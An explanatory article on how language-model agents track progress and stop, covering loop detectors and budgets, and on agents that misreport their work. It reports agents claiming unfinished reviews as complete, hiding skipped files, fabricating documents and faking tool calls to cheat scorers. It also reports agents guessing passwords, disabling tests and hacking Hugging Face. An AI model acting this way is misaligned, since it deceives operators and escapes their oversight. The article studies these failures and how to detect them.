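A language-model agent can infer its progress only from the text in its context, which is the limited amount of text that the model can read at once. This includes the instructions, its earlier tool calls and their results. The agent has no built-in quantity that falls as it gets closer to its goal, whereas a delivery robot can at least count its wheel turns.

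On a long task, the program that runs the agent, called a harness, often replaces older parts of the context with a summary, so the agent may have no record of a step it has already taken. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a missing record on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The model repeated its latest completed tool call 3.3% of the time when the context included that call and its result, and 48.8% of the time when they deleted only that record.

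Many tasks are also open-ended. "Make this program faster" has no fixed list of steps, so the agent can't calculate what percentage is complete. The agent usually decides when to stop, because a typical harness keeps running until the model replies without requesting another tool.

Developers therefore add a measure from outside, usually with one or more of these devices:

| Device | What it stores | Who updates it | What changes the agent's course |
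|---|---|---|---|
| Progress ledger | Judgments about the state of the work, and a count of stalled steps | A language model, at every step | The count passes a limit, which triggers a new plan |
| Feature list and progress file | Required features with pass or fail marks, and notes on past work | The agent, in each session | A feature still has a fail mark, so the next session works on it |
| Loop detector | Recent actions and results | The harness | Too many of them match, so the harness warns or stops the agent |
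| Budget | Steps, time or money used | The harness | The total reaches a limit, which ends the run |

### Magentic-One's progress ledger

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, described a Microsoft system in which a lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs other agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. The Orchestrator keeps a task ledger with known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses and a plan. Before each step, it also fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

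- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is the team making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team is repeating itself or not making progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. The team continues while the counter is 2 or below, which gives it a chance to recover from small errors. Once the counter goes above 2, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates its facts and guesses, and writes a new plan. The other agents then clear their contexts and start again.

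When Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should act next, performance on a benchmark of assistant tasks fell by 31%. The simpler version lacked the plan and explicit instructions as well as the stall counter, so the test doesn't show how much the counter contributed.

The counter is accurate only if the model's answers are. If the web agent has opened six new pages and none contains the needed fact, the Orchestrator may mistake the new pages for progress and leave the counter unchanged. But because the Orchestrator interprets what the steps mean, it can also recognise a loop in which no two steps are identical, which simpler detectors miss.

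### Feature lists and progress files

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) deals with projects too long for one context window. Each new session starts with no memory of the previous ones, so the agent has to leave a record for the next session.

In the first session, an initializer agent turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* reports that the list for a clone of Anthropic's chat website had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. The initializer also sets up a progress file and a Git repository, which keeps a history of changes to the code. Later sessions read these records, work on one feature at a time and update the marks. AI Engineer reports that Anthropic's team stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

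The list supplies the missing total. If 50 of 200 features pass, the project is 25% complete by landmark count. The list also makes it harder for an agent to stop too early, because the other 150 features are still marked as failing. Anthropic had observed later sessions seeing a partly built project and declaring it finished, among other failures, according to ericfode's summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*.

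The agent can still mark a feature as passing without testing it from end to end, which makes the mark unreliable.

In a 2026 successor to this harness, Anthropic gave the testing to a separate agent. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the software, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree on what counts as done. Their agreement for one stage of a video game maker had 27 criteria. A stage fails if any grade falls below its threshold.

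A single agent that received the same request built a game maker whose games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This single comparison is weak evidence of the average benefit. The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Its developer had to revise its instructions several times before its grades were reasonable.

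These devices can also become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be running out of context, so Anthropic's harness periodically gave it a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and the developer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the developer also removed the separate stages and had the evaluator test the work once at the end. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* recommends often questioning the assumptions behind such devices, because they become outdated as models improve.

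### Loop detectors

A loop detector doesn't ask a model for its opinion. It compares recent actions and results, and reacts when they match. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that is on by default and can stop a run when it finds one of these patterns:

- the same action produces the same result at least four times
- the same action produces an error at least three times
- the agent sends at least three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress
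- two action-result pairs alternate for at least six cycles
- the agent keeps running into errors because its context is full

Other tools use similar rules. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* reacts when an agent calls the same tool with the same inputs three times in a row. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* is off by default, but a developer can set it to run the next turn on a stronger model when it finds a loop.

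Some repetition is useful. An agent waiting for a server to restart may check its status every minute and get the same answer ten times. PraisonAI, an open-source agent framework, advises developers to raise the thresholds or turn off one of its detectors in such cases.

Blocking repeated calls doesn't necessarily change what the agent tries to do. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. With the blocker, Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it. An agent needs a record of its actions to avoid repeating them, but it also has to use that record. Adding a record of past actions to the summaries didn't help much, since 52% to 63% of runs still contained a loop.

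### A loop without exact repeats

Suppose an agent has to fix a shop's software, which charges €5.00 for shipping when it should charge €4.50. The agent edits the right line, but the test loads an older copy of the program from another folder, so its edits can't affect the test result.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the test | Expected 4.50, got 5.00 (0.31 s) |
| 2 | Change the line to `fee = 4.50` | File saved |
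| 3 | Run the test | Expected 4.50, got 5.00 (0.29 s) |
| 4 | Change the line to `fee = round(4.50, 2)` | File saved |
| 5 | Run the test | Expected 4.50, got 5.00 (0.33 s) |
| 6 | Change the line to `fee = float("4.50")` | File saved |
| 7 | Run the test | Expected 4.50, got 5.00 (0.30 s) |

The agent could continue like this until its budget runs out. A rule for detecting identical consecutive steps fails because there is always an edit between two test runs. A rule for detecting alternating pairs fails too, because each edit is new. Even the test results differ, since the running time changes. OpenHands also compares the thoughts the agent writes alongside its actions, so a new comment such as "let me check the rounding" would make the same command count as a different action.

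Comparing states instead of actions doesn't solve this. *TIDE* (2026) measures loops by computing a short fingerprint of the environment's state at each step and looking for a cycle of states that occurs twice in a row. In the shipping example, each edit leaves the file in a new state, so no state repeats.

Agents differ greatly in how exactly they repeat themselves. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs and then blocked the work, for example by cutting the connection to the environment where the agent ran its commands. After tool results had made it clear that the agent needed outside help, Kimi K2.5 made another 71 calls on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 made another 74, but 79.3% of Kimi's calls were exact repeats, compared with 5.9% of Haiku's. An exact-match detector would therefore find far more repeats in Kimi's runs than in Haiku's.

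A better detector would ignore small differences between the agent's actions and track their effects. After a lost connection, it could count consecutive connection errors, whatever commands produced them. In the shipping example, it could ignore the running times and raise an alarm after five test runs with the same failure. This could cause a false alarm if the program had two bugs and the agent had fixed only one, because the test might fail in the same way until both were fixed. It therefore makes sense to give the agent a reminder, perhaps to check which copy of the program the test loads, before stopping the run.

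Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested reminders of this kind. Their monitor looked for combinations of evidence, such as a refused edit, a file that belongs to the administrator and a refused attempt to change its permissions. It then prompted the agent to review what work was still possible. Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in 16.3% of blocked runs without the monitor and 42.5% with it. The share of tasks solved once a script removed the blocker rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. But someone has to write a rule for each kind of blocker in advance.

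### Budgets

A step budget can stop an agent without any estimate of its progress. Every step counts toward the limit, even when the agent rewords a command it has already tried. Common agent frameworks offer limits on turns, iterations or recursion, but Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Do Not Stop* that developers sometimes leave them out or put them in the wrong place.

In one project, a function kept calling a model as long as the model's replies included a web search request. Each search made the conversation longer, and the function had no limit of its own. A limit on the agent's turns wouldn't have stopped it, because the whole loop ran inside what would count as a single model call. Hou and colleagues checked 6,549 repositories of agent software and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the repositories. Their method analyses code without running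 it, so it can't find agents that stay within a limit but achieve nothing.

Budgets also stop stalled agents late. In the blocked repair tasks, agents had enough evidence to know they were stuck after about 7.5 steps on average, but the limit was 80 steps. A much lower limit would cut off work that is still going well. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of unresolved runs ended because the agent was still working when its 90 minutes ran out, and a budget stops these runs and stalled ones alike.

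### How often agents loop or stop at the wrong time

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used list of failure types, developed from 150 records of agent runs and then applied to more than 1,600. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a breakdown by these types in which repeated steps make up 15.7% of failures, not recognising when to stop 12.4%, and stopping too early 6.2%. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how many runs contain each problem. Repetition alone is a poor sign of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

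Chen, Singh and colleagues defined a loop more strictly, as a repeated call with the same inputs and exactly the same result. On a benchmark of tasks that require many tool calls, 29.0% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained at least one loop when the model could read its full history, and 57.3% did when it had summaries instead. Across six Qwen and Gemini models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one.

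Loops may cause some of these failures, but an agent may also loop because it can't solve the task. Training Qwen3-8B to avoid loops reduced the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and cut the number of steps by about two thirds, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Similar training raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%. Breaking a loop seems to help most when the agent can find another approach.

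Agents often stop too early on long tasks. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 665 runs of seven models on research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agent ended the run itself in 65.6% of cases, after a median of 32% of the allowed time. Agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of runs. In one task from *SkillHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that stopped after about 65 seconds with a hypothesis but no experiment.

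*BABA-Bench* (2026) points out that a larger budget won't help an agent that stops with most of its budget unused. The agents it tested usually started the work before finishing early, and only 3% of their early finishes contained no operation.

Agents can also continue too long. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), some agents produced a working program, noticed a minor formatting problem, and broke the program while trying to fix the formatting. In the repair tasks that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence to show that help was needed, but 33.5% still used all 80 steps. In 3.8% of the runs, the agent also made unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, always after collecting that evidence.

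Giving the agents a tool for requesting human help reduced the share that used up their budget from 33.5% to 6.6%. It also led to ten cases in which an agent gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

The results vary greatly by model. Without the help tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the limit in 90.4% of blocked runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave up early in *SkillHorizon*, submitting a final answer in 746 of its 855 unsuccessful runs. A model that readily stops when blocked may also stop when it still has useful work to do.

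### Whether to restart a stalled agent

A stalled run can still be worth continuing. Zheng and colleagues studied tasks that graded each attempt, so they could see when an agent last improved its best score. Among runs of the same model on the same task after the same amount of time, those that had gone longer without improvement were less likely to improve in the next step, although this effect was weak on one of the two benchmarks. The size of the next improvement depended on how far the agent's score was below what other runs had reached, and the length of the stall didn't predict it.

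In one example, two runs had each gone about 10% of the time budget without a new best score, so a stall counter would have treated them the same. The run with 65 points later gained another 22.7, while the run with 91 points gained only 1.0.

Zheng and colleagues then used the recorded runs to test rules for stopping and restarting runs. Starting a new attempt whenever the agent quit raised the final score by 4.4 points out of 100 on one benchmark and 3.5 on the other, by using time the agent had left over. Restarting after a stall did no better than simple alternatives with the same working time. Their best rule stopped runs that had little left to gain, but it needed scores from other models on the same task, which an operator with a one-off job won't have.

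## Agents that report work they did not do

An agent's operator usually reads its final message and not the long list of tool calls behind it, and that message can be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, although the database had no record of these changes.

A final report can mislead in several ways. Suppose an operator asks an agent to check 100 invoices and correct any wrong totals. The agent opens 60 of them, corrects two totals and stops. One of the 40 unopened invoices also has a wrong total.

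| Kind of report | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| False success | "All the totals are now correct." | The invoices |
| Overclaim | "I checked all 100 invoices." | The agent's trace |
| Omission | "I checked the invoices and corrected two totals." | The trace, which shows a gap that the report leaves out |
| Honest failure | "I checked 60 of the 100 invoices. The other 40 still need checking." | Nothing, because the report is accurate |

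False success and overclaiming can occur separately. If the 40 unopened invoices had no errors, "all the totals are now correct" would be true, but "I checked all 100 invoices" would still be an overclaim. An agent that opens every invoice but overlooks an error can report false success without misstating what it did. None of these terms implies that the agent meant to deceive.

### File reviews that skipped files

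Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents truthfully report how much of a job they have done. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100), a pre-release check of a payments service (221), a review of mathematical proofs (240) and a plan based on a software team's backlog (519). The prompt asks the agent to state how it scoped its review.

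All five tasks are feasible. No tool is broken, and the files for the largest task take up at most 76% of any proprietary model's context. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

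The test for skipped files is lenient. A file counts as touched if the agent's tool results contain at least one line that appears in no other file, so a search that returns one such line is enough. A file name alone doesn't count. If any file remains untouched, the review is incomplete, and a language model compares the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs, the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not disclosing the omission.

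| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: claimed a complete review | Left the gap undisclosed | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
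| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews were misleading more often than those of Claude Opus 5 (76% against 59%). Grok-4.6 usually just didn't mention the files it had skipped, so counting only explicit overclaims would make it look far more honest than Opus 5.

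These figures are shares of incomplete reviews, but a user doesn't know which reviews are incomplete. Of the 988 reports that mentioned no gap, 622 came from incomplete reviews, so a user who assumed that these reports covered every file would have been wrong 63% of the time.

Some claims were false. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Others were technically true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which it had, but it never opened 85 of them. In an honest run, Claude Opus 5 listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and called a large unread group "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

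An agent can do a good job without reading everything. Someone planning a team's next two weeks can sensibly search the backlog for urgent items and skip the rest, as long as they say so in the plan. The test penalises agents only for failing to disclose what they skipped, and it doesn't measure how thoroughly they read the files they accessed. Among runs that accessed every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

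The language model that classified the reports judged each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but the task was easy because the model received the list of untouched files and only had to compare it with the report.

The rates apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results for that model or for Anthropic's models in general. Five tasks is a small sample, even if each model repeats them many times. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If they overclaim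 more when they believe nobody is watching, the rates in ordinary use could be higher.

### Missed defects

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a payment service that returned full card numbers or a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Left a gap undisclosed | 273 of 650 (42%) |
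| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Admitted a gap | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. But agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so false claims are not a sign of especially careless work. A large share of the honest reports came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. Which files an agent read mattered much more, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 1.8% of the others.

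When an agent overstates how much it reviewed, the harm comes after the review, because the user has no reason to check the files it skipped. Of the 1,702 missed defects, 993 were in reviews with misleading reports.

### Requiring subagents

An agent can divide a long review among subagents, which are other agents that it starts and directs. Smyth and colleagues tested this in another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the rest.

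| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews | 276 of 600 | 183 of 600 |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. That is correct for incomplete reviews, but requiring subagents was still clearly better for users because fewer reviews were incomplete, which reduced the total number of misleading reviews by a third.

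The number of reviews that disclosed a gap fell from 66 to 12. One possible reason is that the main agent sees only a subagent's summary and can't tell what the subagent skipped. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), quoted by Smyth and colleagues, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An operator then receives a summary of a summary, so an overclaim at either level can end up in the final report.

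### False success in customer service

Advani used 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a customer service test with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each run, a program checks whether the agent did what the customer needed by comparing the final state of the company's records or the customer's device with the correct one. The agents, from eight model families, failed in 1,730 runs.

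Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" marked a run as a false success, while phrases such as "unable to process" or "transferring you to a human" marked it as an honest failure. Runs with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Human labels for 200 of the failed runs agreed with the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

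| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

Advani gives the share of airline and retail failures that were false successes as 45–48% in some places and 44–52% in others. The counts support the narrower range. Telecom had 15 of the 616 false successes, which leaves 601 among the 1,288 failures in the other two domains, or 46.7%. If the airline rate is 45%, the retail rate must be about 47.5%, which explains why it appears as both 47% and 48%, and neither rate can be as high as 52%.

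Agents in these two domains also completed 4,538 runs successfully. If all of those runs ended with a claim of success, about 12% of all success claims in the two domains were false.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the phone's state independently, so an agent would struggle to persuade the customer that a broken phone worked. This may explain the 3% rate, but telecom also differs from the other domains in other ways, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

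False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason at length before it answers, and its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani also studied AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping, payment and music apps. Some agents end a run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry.

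Much of the gap between that figure and the much lower one for customer service comes from what Advani counted. The 1,879 runs leave out 1,042 others in which the same kinds of agent stopped without writing anything. Counting those as failures too lowers the share of false successes to 49%. Leaving the ambiguous messages out of the customer-service figures raises them to 54% for the airline and 63% for retail. The AppWorld runs also came from much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

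### Why language-model judges missed false successes

Developers often ask another language model to read an agent's trace and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five models and several prompts on the customer-service runs. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the trace without the agent's last message, separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.64. Giving the judge the correct list of actions didn't help (AUROC 0.63).

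The judges seem to have treated confident wording as evidence of success. Three of them rated runs with phrases such as "I cannot" as much more likely to have failed than runs with phrases such as "successfully", even when both had failed. But the wording explains only part of the problem, because hiding the last message raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64. These judges are fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

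Simple text classifiers did better, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks that were not in their training data. One counts the words and word pairs in a run, multiplies each count by a weight learned from earlier runs, and adds up the results. It takes about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a judge. It has learned which wording tends to accompany false success at a particular company, but it doesn't verify what the agent reports.

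The classifier may have done well partly by learning the labelling rule, because Advani labelled a failure as a false success only if its last message contained certain phrases, while real successes could end with any message. This probably doesn't explain most of the result, because a classifier trained without the last message did nearly as well as one trained on that message alone.

Two of Advani's other comparisons are less convincing. One measures what share of false successes each method finds if a person reviews the most suspicious 10% of runs. The classifier found 72% and the best judge 13%. But the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of the runs. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the proportion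 of false successes.

The other comparison uses AppWorld, where a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 and the best judge reached 0.54. All of these runs had failed, and the test was to separate those the agent had reported as successes from those it had reported as failures. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. The agent's own "success" or "fail" entry already showed what the classifier was predicting.

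Even the customer-service classifier needs examples from the company that will use it. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.7. Adding 100 labelled examples of false success and 100 of honest failure from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.83. Someone has to check which claims were true before labelling those examples.

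### Why agents claim unfinished work

The simplest explanation is that the agent doesn't know it has failed, and this surely happens. The agent may have lost part of its record when the harness shortened its context, or it may have believed a subagent's incorrect report. But this can't explain the results of an experiment that deliberately broke agents' tools. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models tasks that the agents couldn't complete as requested, for example because the tool for reading a file returned an error. The agents could see the error and only had to report it.

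When a file was unreadable, Kimi K2 didn't report the failure in 97.5% of runs. GPT-4.1, the most honest model on this task, didn't report it in 27.5%. When the folder contained a readable file with a similar name, most models often used that file without mentioning the switch. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download. Guo and colleagues counted a made-up answer as honest if the agent gave any hint that it was made up, so a strict definition doesn't explain these rates.

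Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations that involve training. In the first, training rewards reports that look successful. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a review that looks complete, *a* points for one that admits a gap and 0 for a false claim that it catches. If it catches a share *q* of false claims, a false claim earns 1 − *q* points on average, so it pays better than honesty whenever

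1 − *q* > *a*

If an honest partial review scores 0.3 points, the grader has to catch more than 70% of false claims for honest reports to score higher on average than false ones. A grader that sees only the final report will catch very few.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite a study in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate.

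Their second explanation is that training never rewarded a false claim but also never taught the model to avoid one. If the training tasks were short enough that the model always did the work it reported, "do the work and report it" and "report that the work is done" earned the same reward. The difference would appear only later, on jobs where the work is long but claiming to have done it is still easy. This explanation fits the finding that small collections of files didn't reliably produce overclaims, but the first one does too, because false claims save more effort on longer jobs.

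The evidence favours the explanation that training rewarded the appearance of work, at least for o3, whose training OpenAI could examine. Nobody has offered similar evidence for the other explanation, and OverclaimBench can't distinguish between the two. A developer could distinguish between them by searching training records for false claims that earned a high reward. Finding many would support the first explanation, and finding almost none would support the second.

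A result from AppWorld seems to count against the idea that agents make false claims to save effort. Among failed runs with a status entry, agents falsely reported success in 88% of runs on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. By contrast, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks. The two measures differ, though, and the AppWorld figure may be lower for hard tasks simply because they produce more error messages that an agent can't overlook.

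### Training models to admit failure

If training favors false claims because it rewards honesty too little, developers can increase that reward. OpenAI did this after the problems with o3 by training models on infeasible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, and 93.6% of those runs were misleading.

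This shows that the training wasn't enough, but not whether it had any effect, because Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3 or a version of GPT-5.6 without it. A likely reason it fell short is that a model can learn to report that a file is missing without learning to report that it skipped 85 files on a long reading list.

OpenAI has also experimented with training models to confess. After its normal answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and a grader rewards this confession only for honesty. An admission doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so *a* in the formula no longer has to compete with the reward for looking successful. This is a good way to remove the incentive to hide a shortcut, but it can't help when the agent doesn't know the work is incomplete, for instance because a subagent skipped the files. The operator also has to read the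 confession as well as the answer.

Asking for honesty in the prompt is easier, but Guo and colleagues found that it reduced the deceptive behaviour only slightly. They also found that the behaviour was more common when the task required a strict output format. An agent that may only answer A, B, C or D cannot report that it couldn't open the file, so adding "unable to determine" as an option is a simple improvement.

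Developers' own tests can make a model look much more honest than OverclaimBench does. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model summarised its coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of 100 runs. Both figures can be right because the tests measure different things, but a low rate on coding summaries evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on long reviews.

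Newer models aren't necessarily more honest. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", mainly because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found that its latest models communicate more clearly than earlier ones. But a clear report can still be false, and Smyth and colleagues tested earlier models.

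### Checking claims against the trace

An overclaim is about the past, so it can be refuted immediately using the agent's trace, unlike an overconfident forecast. For a file review, the harness can list the files that appear in the tool results and compare them with the files the agent was supposed to read. This comparison requires no judgment and would have exposed every incomplete review in OverclaimBench, including those whose reports were technically true. A language model can help compare the agent's claim with the list, which is much easier than working out from a long conversation whether the agent succeeded.

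A trace can show that an agent never opened a file, but not that it checked a file properly. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual approval, in some runs the model approved the proof, restated the faulty step in corrected form, and said it had checked the argument line by line. The trace would show that the model had received every line, so that claim would pass a check against the trace.

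The trace also has to be authentic. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. According to Smyth and colleagues, the agents expected the test's scorer to read their traces, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 traces showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The harness should therefore record tool calls somewhere the agent can't edit.

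OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, but it reports that this model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6-sol. Comparing a model's claims with tool records has the advantage of not depending on what the model reveals about its reasoning.

### Checking the end state

Catching false success requires checking the result itself. After an agent reports a refund, a separate program can look in the payment system for a refund of the right amount to the right customer. A position sensor on the valve at Three Mile Island would have been the same kind of check. If such a check is available, it makes little sense to have a language model or text classifier guess from the conversation whether the refund exists.

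Something other than the agent has to check the work, for the same reason that an agent shouldn't mark its own feature list. The check also has to cover the whole request. A program that checks only the refund will approve a run in which the agent refunded the right amount but also cancelled the wrong flight.

Many tasks have no end state that a program can check. For example, nothing in a billing service's files shows that an audit has found every security flaw. An operator can instead use OverclaimBench's method and plant a few known defects in a copy of the files. An agent with a 50% chance of finding each defect has only about a 6% chance of finding all of four planted defects, if the chances are independent. An agent that finds all four therefore probably has a better than 50% chance of finding each defect, at least for defects similar to the planted ones.

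## What to tell the operator, and when

An accurate report is useless if it arrives too late to act on, or if the operator overlooks it among many others. Designers therefore need rules for when a machine should report. Feltovich and colleagues summarise one such rule, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed in their work on teamwork among software agents. A team member must tell the others when the team's goal has been achieved, or has become impossible or irrelevant.

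Suppose two delivery robots are each carrying half of a dinner order when the customer cancels, and only one of them receives the cancellation. Under the rule, that robot has to tell the other one and can't just turn around. The rule is general, so developers don't need a separate procedure for every event that can end a task.

However, the robot on the icy curb could follow this rule and never report anything. It hasn't reached the customer, the customer still wants the food, and the delivery is still possible because a passerby might push the robot free. If it waits for proof that it will never arrive, its battery may run out first. The rule needs a fourth condition, such as a missed deadline, to cover stalls and delays.

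Feltovich and colleagues wrote more detailed rules for their port survey, in which a remote commander and a lieutenant in the field worked with seven robots.

| Event | Whom the robot must tell | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts a command | Whoever gave the command | Remote driving and questions |
| The status of a continuing task changes | Whoever requested the task | None |
| It completes, aborts or fails at a requested task | Whoever requested the task | Successful remote driving and answered questions |
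| Someone above the team leader gives it a task | The team leader | None |
| It starts or finishes a task on its own initiative | The team leader | None |
| A joint task ends | The other participants | None |
| The team's goal is aborted and no longer applies | The team | None |

A status change could be that a searching robot has found the intruder or lost sight of him again. The rule about the team leader prevents confusion when the commander gives a new task to a robot that the lieutenant is directing. The lieutenant gets a notice and doesn't have to wonder why the robot is driving away.

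The exceptions cover things the operator can already see. Someone driving a robot by remote control sends many small commands and watches it respond, so a confirmation of each one would be a nuisance. The robot must still report failures.

This makes sense for remote driving, but designers should be careful about extending it to everything on a display. The captain of the China Airlines 747 could have seen the control wheel turning but didn't look. A better test is whether the operator is using the information at that moment, as a person steering a robot almost has to be.

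Messages can also fail to get through. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that a team agree in advance on a safe default behaviour for any robot that loses contact. The choice matters a great deal if many robots lose contact at once.

### What a status message leaves out

Many robots, including those that use Nav2, run on the Robot Operating System (ROS). Its standard interface for long tasks provides feedback while the robot works, then a final status of succeeded, aborted or cancelled. "Aborted" means the robot's software ended the task without completing it, and "cancelled" means someone called off the task.

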